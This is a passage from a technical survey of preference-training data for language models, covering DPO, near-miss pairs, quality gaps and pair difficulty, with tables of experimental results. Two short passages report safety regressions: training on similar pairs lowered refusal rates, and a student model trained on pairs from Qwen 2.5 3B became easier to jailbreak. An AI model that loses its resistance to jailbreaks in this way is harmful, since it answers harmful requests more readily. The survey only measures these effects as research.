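Training on pairs of similar responses can lower the probability of both responses, which is an objection to using near-miss pairs. The strongest evidence of harm is a fall in refusals after training on pairs with a narrow quality gap. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers, and each set alone lowered the refusal rate.

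"Unintentional Unalignment" also trained Llama 3 on pairs of one-word responses. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to an average low of 0.03. This displacement was benign because the words that gained probability were other forms of "yes", such as the lower-case form. Training the same model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. The lost probability plausibly follows the difference between the two responses. If that difference is the one that matters, the texts that gain probability will tend to share the chosen response's merit. If the responses mean the same thing, the difference is incidental and the probability may go anywhere. A near-miss pair should then suffer less from displacement than a pair of equally good responses, though these experiments cover only single words.

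Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They first trained Qwen models to imitate GPT-4o's programs, then ran DPO with a correct GPT-4o program as the chosen response and a failed attempt as the rejected one. Every rejected program failed at least one test, so label errors cannot explain the results. After the imitation training, many of the model's own failures were near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, for example, a near miss might return zero when all the numbers are negative, while a cruder failure might return the smallest number. The near miss takes the maximum, as the correct program does, so there is less difference between the two to contrast.

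Cruder failures made better rejected programs in experiments by Cai and colleagues. When they replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's rejected programs with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its success rate rose from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent. Smaller models supplied better rejected programs in all 18 combinations the researchers tried, with students of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Choosing failures to which the reference model assigned lower probability also helped, even among samples from a single source. Part of the benefit did not depend on the programs' particular faults, because rejected programs still worked better than gibberish of the same length after the researchers assigned them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens.

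This is good evidence against using near misses in plain DPO when the model already assigns them high probability. It doesn't test edited pairs directly, because the rejected response is a model's own failed program, not a copy of GPT-4o's correct program with a single fault added. The loss also didn't separately push up the probability of the chosen response, and in CLAIR doing so made the difference between 0.55 and 7.65 points.

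Displacement doesn't affect reward models, so for them the benefit of near-miss pairs should outweigh the drawbacks. The text that the two responses share is unlikely to mislead the model, so the main risk is that the editor leaves traces that mislead it.

In DPO, the benefit should outweigh displacement until the model learns to distinguish the right step from the wrong one. After that, displacement should dominate, especially when the error comes early in a long response. Yuan and colleagues suggest a loss that masks most tokens, which would still teach the distinction while removing much of the interference.

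A designer can compute the CHES score of every edited pair before training to look for dangerous near-miss pairs. The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so replacing part of a response is a safer way to damage it than adding to it.

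## Experiments that build pairs with a chosen gap

The ideal test of the quality gap would keep the prompts and chosen responses fixed and vary only how much worse the rejected responses are. In practice, changing the gap usually changes something else too, such as the quality of the chosen response or the style of the rejected one. The experiments below control the gap in different ways, and some of their results differ because of these other changes.

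### Two hundred samples from one model

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, started from the common method of pairing the best of five samples with the worst, as scored by a reward model, and then drew more samples per prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 45.2 per cent with five samples to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400, even though the best of 400 answers is better than the best of five.

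Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They kept seven responses: the best, the worst, and those scoring nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a separate dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of these responses. They then used DPO to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on each dataset, for a total of 84 runs.

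Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18 per cent, compared with 34.63 per cent for μ + 2σ paired with μ + σ. None of the 21 combinations made a model worse than before training. Xiao and colleagues then repeated 11 of them for the same model with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate, best of 400 chosen (%) | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen (%) |
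|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

The rows from μ + 2σ to μ − 2σ fit the prediction that gains level off as the gap widens. When the chosen response is the best one, lowering the rejected response from μ + 2σ to the mean adds almost 20 points, and lowering it another 2σ adds less than one.

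The sharp drop in the first row seems to come from the worst response itself, and can't be caused by the width of the gap. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 400 lie about 3σ from the mean. Pairing the best with μ − 2σ then gives a score margin of about 5σ, and so does pairing μ + 2σ with the worst. Despite the similar margins, the win rate was 49.1 per cent for the first pairing and 39.4 per cent for the second.

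A small change is enough to avoid this. In the runs with 200 samples, replacing the worst response with the one nearest to μ − 2σ raised the win rate from 43.1 to 48.1 per cent. A normal distribution would put only four or five of the 200 responses below μ − 2σ, so the replacement is roughly the fifth-worst response. The worst response may fail in an unusual way, such as endless repetition, that has little in common with the model's ordinary mistakes.

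Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to these outliers, and the training loss was lowest for pairs of the best and worst samples. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. The expected difference between the best and worst scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n) with the number of samples n. They put this difference into the DPO loss and conclude that the learning signal fades as n grows, but the DPO loss contains the implicit margin, not the reward model's scores.

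### A remedy that resembles semi-hard mining

Their remedy is to use the best of all n samples as the chosen response, but always use the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe this as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, though the table suggests that this discrepancy matters little. As n rose from 5 to 200, the win rate improved for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

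Pairing the best and worst of all samples increases the average score margin from 2.3σ with five samples to 5.5σ with 200. If the rejected response is instead the worst of only five samples, the margin reaches 3.9σ, and the whole increase comes from improvement in the chosen response. The worst of five is usually bad enough for the label to be right but still a fairly typical answer from the model. Semi-hard mining in face recognition also takes negatives from a middle band.

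The resemblance is weaker in two respects. FaceNet chose negatives by the current network's distances, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a separate reward model's scores and fixed the pairs before training. Also, the easy triplets that semi-hard mining leaves out would have had no effect on the network, while the extreme responses that the remedy leaves out are harmful.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. With 400 samples, pairing the best response with the one at μ − 2σ gave 49.1 per cent, almost four points above Xiao and colleagues' own five-sample run. But Meng, Xia and Chen reported 48.2 per cent for DPO with five samples on the same model, and 53.7 per cent for SimPO.

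### Pairing models of different sizes

Geng and colleagues controlled the gap by choosing which models to pair. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, which gave an average score margin for each pairing. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had so far learned only by imitation, and averaged its results on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

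The average rose with the score margin up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. It did not drop at the widest margins, unlike in Xiao and colleagues' results, perhaps because even the widest pairings used ordinary answers from a small model rather than the worst of several hundred.

Training made the student model worse in two pairings, where the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32-billion or 14-billion one. In each run, the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is most harmful when both responses are much better than anything the student writes, because training then discourages good behaviour. Label errors could also contribute, since these models are close in quality.

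Size was a fairly good guide to quality when the models were further apart. When the pairs compared a 3-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion one, GPT-4o's verdict matched the size-based label 80.5 per cent of the time. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o's verdicts did not help, as the student averaged 62.9 with the new labels and 63.4 with the old ones. This is evidence against the prediction that a better judge would recover lost performance, at least for pairs with a moderate gap. But GPT-4o has biases of its own, and the student trained on its labels wrote longer answers.

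The next table compares three of these cheap datasets with the Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o picked the best responses from a pool of strong models.

| Preference data | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The student trained on the best cheap dataset performed about as well as the one trained on the expensive Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o gave the cheap dataset's chosen responses a lower average score (3.98 compared with 4.44). The students' results differed by 0.4, which means little because both groups of developers picked the best of several random seeds.

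In most of these pairings, a wider gap also meant a better chosen response, since the widest gaps require a large model on one side. Geng and colleagues avoided this confound in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, so the chosen responses were no better than what the model could already write. Its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but it can only come from the contrast with the weaker answers.

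A model that is better on average can still be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, meaning that cleverly worded prompts more often get it to answer harmful requests. When a student was trained to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's responses, its score on tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the training prompts may account for much of the fall, but Geng and colleagues suspect that the student also learned this weakness from the contrast between the two models' responses.

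### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved that this can work in a much simpler setting. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 or 0 depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A model is a direction θ in the same space. If the angle between θ and the true direction θ* is α degrees, the model's accuracy is 1 − α/180, so an angle of 36 degrees gives 80 per cent.

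Two teachers label every input, and one of them is more accurate than the other. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label with the loss

loss = −[log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)].

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖,

the difference between the teachers' directions. Write α_c, α_r and α_0 for the cosines between θ* and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The part of the update that points along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. The student starts to improve if

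(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × N,

where N measures how far those errors line up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs work once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

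The proof explains the direction of the improvement better than its size. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the student peaks at about 80.2 per cent. If training never stopped, it would end up at 57 per cent, below both teachers, because the difference between them contains far more error than signal. With the worse teacher at 50 per cent instead of 60, the peak is 80.8. The benefit keeps growing with the gap because this loss, unlike DPO's, gives a pair the same weight however well the student has learned it. The proof therefore can't explain why real gains level off at 0.55.

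### Two models also have two styles

If the larger model's response always wins, any habit of that model predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a fraction p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller one's. Someone who can see only that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

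½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

At rates of 80 and 30 per cent, the accuracy is 75 per cent, and collecting more prompts doesn't reduce it. The overall rates can also hide a strong cue. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in conversation, the average difference may be zero even though headings still predict the label on each kind of prompt. When the pairs come from many models, much of the effect of such habits cancels out.

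To test this, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset whose responses came from many models and whose labels came from a language model acting as judge. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, labelling the larger model's response as preferred. The original data improved the average score of all six student models they tried. The data from the single Qwen3 pair made three of them worse, and the other three either did not change or scored well below what they had reached with the original data. They then trained OLMo 2 1B, the model others had designed the dataset for. The original data raised its average on four tests by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average across several pairs. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most students, which suggests that variety itself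 matters.

Geng and colleagues had found the opposite with a larger model from the same family. Training on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with its original data. Some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as those that set a 32B model over a 7B one, may have been far too strong for a 1B student, as the 72B pairs were for Tülu. That doesn't explain the failures with Qwen3 0.6B. For now, a designer can't assume that a pairing that worked for one student will work for another.

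At least one released family of models, the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3, has used such pairs (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In part of the preference data for its instruction-following models, responses from Qwen3 32B are preferred over responses from Qwen3 0.6B, following Geng and colleagues. The developers combined these pairs with others judged by a GPT model and with longer conversations. For the last turn of each conversation, they paired responses either from the same two Qwen models or from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o's response preferred.

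The Olmo developers found that the larger model also wrote longer responses, so length revealed the label. In the chat and conversation data, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. In Geng and colleagues' own data, the rejected responses were longer. When they paired chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 709 and 777 tokens. They suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Limiting the length difference works whichever response is longer, but it doesn't remove other differences in style.

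### Holding the chosen response fixed

In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, the chosen response often changed along with the gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues varied the two separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the responses with a reward model. The responses came from various models, so those that differ in rank can also differ in source. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Geng and colleagues had also used. Before training, the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.7 per cent. Each result is an average of three runs.

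| Chosen | Rejected | Score of chosen | Score margin | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Second best | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Best | Middle | −0.9 | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Second worst | −0.9 | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Second best | Worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8 |

When the best response was always the chosen one, more than tripling the score margin added 2.9 points. Improving the chosen response mattered much more. Of two datasets with score margins of about 4, the one that used the best response as the chosen response did almost 8 points better than the one that used the middle response.

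Swapping only the rejected responses in other datasets gave a similar result. Widening the score margin from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0 per cent. With a different set of chosen responses, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2 per cent. These small gains are the cleanest estimates of the gap's own effect.

Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

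π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β).

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO's optimal policy is the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO is unlikely to produce answers much better than the chosen ones.

That conclusion doesn't hold for the small values of β that developers normally use. Suppose the reference model, which also supplies the rejected responses, gives good answers 10 per cent of the time, fair ones 60 per cent and poor ones 30 per cent. Among the chosen responses, the shares are 15, 65 and 20 per cent. At a β of 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected share for each type of answer to the tenth power, and the resulting model gives good answers 81 per cent of the time. In principle, a slight difference between two mediocre sets of answers can therefore make a model much better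 than either set, as Geng and colleagues found. In practice, training stops well before this point, and the model can learn the wrong difference.

They also considered DPO in which each rejected response is a fresh sample from the model in training. A model's probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over its own samples. If the pairs have roughly equal weights, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving mostly imitation of the chosen responses. In their test, this kind of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for plain imitation of the same chosen responses.

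Imitation alone came within a point of the best result in the table. But in Geng and colleagues' experiments, DPO with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model did better than imitating a 72-billion-parameter one, and using chosen responses better than the student's own added little. The choice of test probably explains part of this difference. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges whole answers, so copying the style of good responses directly raises the score. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effect on this test, whereas most of Geng and colleagues' 11 tests check for a correct answer.

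### Making the rejected response harder

Jin and colleagues started from document search and varied how difficult the rejected response was for the model. They trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on school-level word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The chosen response was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources, listed here from easiest to hardest:

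- an answer to an unrelated request from another dataset
- an answer to a different mathematics problem
- a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at temperature 1
- a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks low-probability words, so wrong answers sampled at a low temperature tend to be the mistakes the model is most likely to make. After three rounds of DPO, each with new samples, models trained with harder rejected responses solved more problems.

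The labels here are clean because nobody had to judge which answer was better, so this result is good support for the prediction that hard pairs do better with clean labels. However, it is weak evidence about the quality gap. A wrong answer is equally wrong at either temperature, and the last two sources differ in how probable that answer is under the model. The first two sources also differ from the others in topic, so a model could learn to reject their answers without doing any arithmetic.

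The result conflicts with the programming experiments in "Smaller Models, Better Rejects", where failures to which the model assigned lower probability made better rejected responses. Displacement was probably a greater risk there, because the student had already learned to imitate the model that wrote the chosen programs. Jin and colleagues also drew new mistakes from the latest model in every round, as ANCE does with documents, so a mistake that the model had stopped making would not have stayed in the data for long.

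They also used several negatives per prompt, as in ordinary contrastive learning, and applied InfoNCE with implicit rewards as the scores, so one easy negative no longer makes the whole comparison uninformative. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 41.4 to 43.4 per cent for a small Gemma model and from 36.4 to 38.4 per cent for a Mistral model. But these runs used four samples per prompt, while the DPO runs used only two, so the chosen responses were probably better as well.

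On open-ended requests, a reward model chose between two samples drawn at the same temperature. Lowering the temperature improved the trained model at first, which Jin and colleagues attribute to harder rejected responses. Below a temperature of about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma, the win rate fell because the two samples became so similar that there was little difference to learn from.

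## Experiments that select pairs by difficulty

A designer who already has a preference dataset can sort its pairs by difficulty and train on only some of them. This takes fewer resources than generating new responses but gives less control, because easy and difficult pairs usually also differ in their prompts and in the quality of their chosen responses. The published results conflict. Several research groups got better models by discarding difficult pairs, while another got better models by training only on difficult pairs.

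### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by how long a model takes to learn a pair. A pair's *learned step* is the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They measured it on pairs outside the training data, so the order in which the model saw its training pairs could not directly affect the result. They repeated the measurement on 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten training subsets per model. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across all 40 runs, so a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one model.

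Measuring the learned step requires checking the model after every update, so they used a substitute that takes less compute, the *validation loss*. They split the data in half, ran DPO on one half and calculated the DPO loss of each pair in the other, then averaged the results over three splits. The pairs with the highest loss are essentially those with the smallest implicit margins. A loss above 0.69, its value at a margin of zero, means a model trained on the other half of the data ranks the two responses opposite to the label.

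Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller collection of high-quality pairs. They compared ordinary training in random order with training on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and with training on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent in random order. They tracked each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, using a reward model as the judge. In the easiest-to-hardest runs, performance declined once training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent across the four models. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

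Label errors are the most obvious explanation for the decline. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent of pairs in Argilla-7k. The decline persisted, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing every label helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30 per cent of the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the reversal would leave 70 per cent mislabelled, and if the labels were random, it would make no difference. The test also used the cleaner of the two datasets. The decline was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, so label errors probably explain part of the decline.

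Gao and colleagues argue instead that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs, and fitted a parabola to the win rates. The curve peaked at 64 per cent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. This fits the prediction that the best quality gap shrinks as the model improves. However, the exact percentages depend on the choice of curve, and the study measured difficulty by the implicit margin rather than the quality gap.

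Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs. It raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 per cent compared with ordinary DPO. It requires training six extra models, each on half the data, which takes about as much computation as three full training runs. The measured gain may be somewhat too high, because they chose to keep 50 per cent of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the same 805 prompts that AlpacaEval 2 uses.

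### Score margins and counted faults

UltraFeedback contains a rating for each response, and in about half of its pairs the two ratings differ by less than one point. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the dataset into three groups by score margin and drew 5,000 pairs from each. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each set. Sets with wider margins produced higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with or without the correction for length.

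The wide-margin pairs also gave a lower training loss and larger implicit margins, but these are weak evidence of a better model, since pairs that are easy to tell apart produce both. The comparison of win rates doesn't isolate the effect of the score margin, because a wide margin requires a chosen response with a fairly high rating, while a narrow one can separate two poor answers. When Pan, Cai and colleagues varied the margin and the quality of the chosen response separately, quality mattered much more.

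Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, used a more concrete measure, the number of requirements in the prompt that each response satisfies. GPT-4o-mini checks each requirement, such as a word limit, separately. Suppose a prompt has six requirements, A to F, and one response satisfies A, B, C and D while the other satisfies D, E and F. Preferring the first because it satisfies more of them would also train the model to break E and F. Huang and colleagues therefore reverse E and F in the prompt, for example by turning a maximum length into a minimum. The first response now satisfies all six requirements and the second satisfies only D, so the gap grows from one requirement to five.

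They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three sets of 5,000 such pairs. SysBench tests whether a model keeps following standing instructions over a five-turn conversation, and Multi-IF is a similar test over three turns.

| Requirements on which the responses differ | SysBench, requirements satisfied (%) | SysBench, replies satisfying all (%) | Multi-IF, first turn (%) | Multi-IF, third turn (%) |
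|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 61.3 |

On SysBench, going from one difference to two added at least 2 points, and further differences added almost nothing, which matches the prediction that gains level off. On Multi-IF, most of the gain came from the widest gaps.

Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of wide gaps to errors by GPT-4o-mini. If 10 per cent of the differences it reports are false and the errors are independent, a pair with one reported difference has a one in ten chance of containing no real difference, while a pair with three has a one in a thousand chance. However, a pair with three differences also trains the model on three requirements instead of one, so the wide-gap set contained more to learn. Selecting wide gaps wasn't necessary, since a model trained on another 5,000 pairs,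 sampled from their full data without regard to the gap, scored 83.5 and 70.9 per cent on the two SysBench measures.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to separate difficulty from other influences by assuming an *oracle* reward model, whose scores count as the true quality of each response. They studied reward models, DPO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. Easier pairs, meaning those with a larger difference in reward, consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models, and did so even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20 per cent of the data often matched or beat training on the whole dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

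This result may contradict the prediction that narrow-gap pairs do better with clean labels, depending on how the oracle's scores determine the labels. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, there are no label errors, and the result is strong evidence against the prediction. If the labels are drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, many narrow-gap pairs still have label errors, and the result doesn't test the prediction. Even with perfect labels, some of the easy pairs' advantage could come from the higher quality of their chosen responses.

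*Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports an apparently opposite result for GRPO. With a fixed annotation budget, training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47 per cent, and training on the easiest gave the smallest. But a hard example here is a task that the base model often fails, not a pair of similar responses. GRPO samples several answers to each task and compares the reward of each with the group's average. If every answer is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a hard task only some of the time, GRPO has both correct and incorrect answers to compare, and the quality gap between them can be wide.

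### The case for small implicit margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, because these have the largest gradient weights in DPO. They measured the margins with a different model from the one they were about to train. It was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, and they used its earlier checkpoint as the reference model. They kept the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the smallest margins.

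They rank by the signed margin, so a pair at −2 counts as harder than a pair at 0. They argue, among other things, that the model is least certain about which response is better when the margin is zero, but their rule doesn't select the pairs nearest to zero. If the scoring model ranks at least 10 per cent of a dataset's pairs in the opposite order to their labels, every selected pair has a negative margin. Such a rate is likely, since the DPO model that Chittepu and colleagues trained ranked 29 per cent of held-out UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. The method therefore probably selects the pairs on which the scoring model and the label disagree most strongly. Some of these pairs are mislabelled, while others are correctly labelled and are genuine hard negatives for the scoring model.

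Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: SHP, which contains human preferences, and three with synthetic labels. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated it on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length.

| Dataset | Reward model, smallest margins (%) | Reward model, random tenth (%) | Reward model, all pairs (%) | DPO, smallest margins (%) | DPO, random tenth (%) | DPO, all pairs (%) |
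|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Compared with a random tenth of the data, the selected pairs improved the reward model by 1.3 to 4.0 points and DPO by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Compared with the full data, they improved the reward model only on SHP, and DPO clearly on Skywork and RLHFlow. On Skywork, however, DPO did better even with a random tenth than with the full data, so training on fewer pairs accounted for much of the gain there.

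The largest loss was in reasoning on Skywork, where the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 83.5 per cent with all the pairs to 61.4 per cent with the selected tenth. A random tenth gave 63.4 per cent, so the choice of pairs explains little of the loss. Reasoning apparently needs more examples. On Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with deliberately difficult conversational comparisons, accuracy was 77.9 per cent with the selected pairs, 64.3 per cent with a random tenth and 68.9 per cent with all the pairs.

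Part of the benefit could come from length, since the selected responses were longer than average. When Qi and colleagues chose the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs instead, the reward model scored 73.0 per cent, about 1 point above random selection but 3 points below their method. The choice of scoring model made little difference, with three models giving results between 74.9 and 75.9 per cent.

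They also varied how much of SHP they kept. The hardest 5 per cent gave a RewardBench score of only 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the hardest 10 per cent and 71.1 for the hardest 15 per cent. A high rate of label errors among the pairs with the most negative margins, similar to the high rate of false negatives among the hardest negatives in contrastive learning, would explain the low score better than a shortage of data. A shortage is unlikely because 5 per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3.

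### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies differ in much more than which pairs they favour.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | What measured it | Source of labels | Baseline | Test | Pairs that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on held-out pairs | DPO models trained on the other half of the data | Mostly ratings by language models | All pairs | AlpacaEval 2 and other chat tests | Low loss |
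| Pang and colleagues | Score margin | Language models that rated the responses | The same ratings | Sets with other margins | AlpacaEval 2 | Wide margin |
| Huang and colleagues | Number of requirements on which the responses differ | GPT-4o-mini | The same checks | Sets with other gaps | SysBench, Multi-IF | Two or more differences |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Difference in reward | Oracle reward model | – | Harder pairs, all pairs | – | Wide gap |
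| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin | A separate model after DPO | Human preferences or synthetic labels | Random tenth, all pairs | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 | Small or negative margin |

Whether hard or easy pairs work better can depend on how difficulty is measured. A narrow score margin or a small difference in the number of broken requirements makes a label less reliable, but a small implicit margin need not. A designer could therefore follow both advice to use easy pairs and advice to use hard ones by choosing pairs with a large score margin and a small implicit margin, as alignment potential does. The difference between the two margins also explains how Lin and colleagues could get better reward models from pairs with wide score margins, and Qi and colleagues from pairs with small implicit margins.

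Gao and colleagues rank pairs by almost the same quantity as Qi and colleagues but keep the opposite end of the ranking. *Less is More* (2025) agrees with Gao and colleagues about which end to keep. It combines score margins and implicit margins into a single measure and selects the pairs that score high on it, on the grounds that errors in a reward model can reverse a preference.

The choice of scoring model may explain some of the conflict. Gao and colleagues scored each pair with models trained on other pairs from the same dataset. A pair with a high loss therefore conflicts with the pattern in most of that dataset, either because its label is wrong or because it is an exception with few similar pairs for the model to learn from. Qi and colleagues used models trained on other data. A pair can conflict with such a model because the new dataset's labels reflect a preference that the old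 dataset's labels did not, and many other pairs in the new dataset may reflect the same preference. If this explanation is right, a negative margin is a bad sign when the scoring model was trained on the same dataset, but can be a good sign when it was trained on other data. Neither group tested this explanation, which would require scoring one dataset both ways and training the same model on each selection.

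The amount of data also matters. Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO with only the easiest tenth of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept half or more. On AlpacaEval 2, the easiest tenth never beat a random tenth. The two results on easy pairs could both be right, because the easiest tenth may contain too little that is new while the easiest half contains enough. This would not explain why the hardest tenth does well by itself.

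The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to on UltraFeedback, the only dataset both used. There, DPO trained on the pairs with the smallest margins did 0.9 points better than DPO trained on a random tenth of the data, but no better than DPO trained on the full dataset. The clearest gains over the full data came on Skywork and RLHFlow, which Gao and colleagues did not test. If labels in those two datasets are more reliable, strongly negative margins would more often result from a mistake by the scoring model.

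Selective DPO has also given uneven results when tested by other researchers. When Pang and colleagues used it on Llama 3 8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.8 to 30.4 per cent, but the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 9.4 to 8.9. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, its length-corrected rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 19.5 for ordinary DPO. So large a gap suggests a failure in the setup rather than harm from easy pairs. The first result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the benefit of easy pairs may come from longer answers.

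### Training on easy pairs before hard ones

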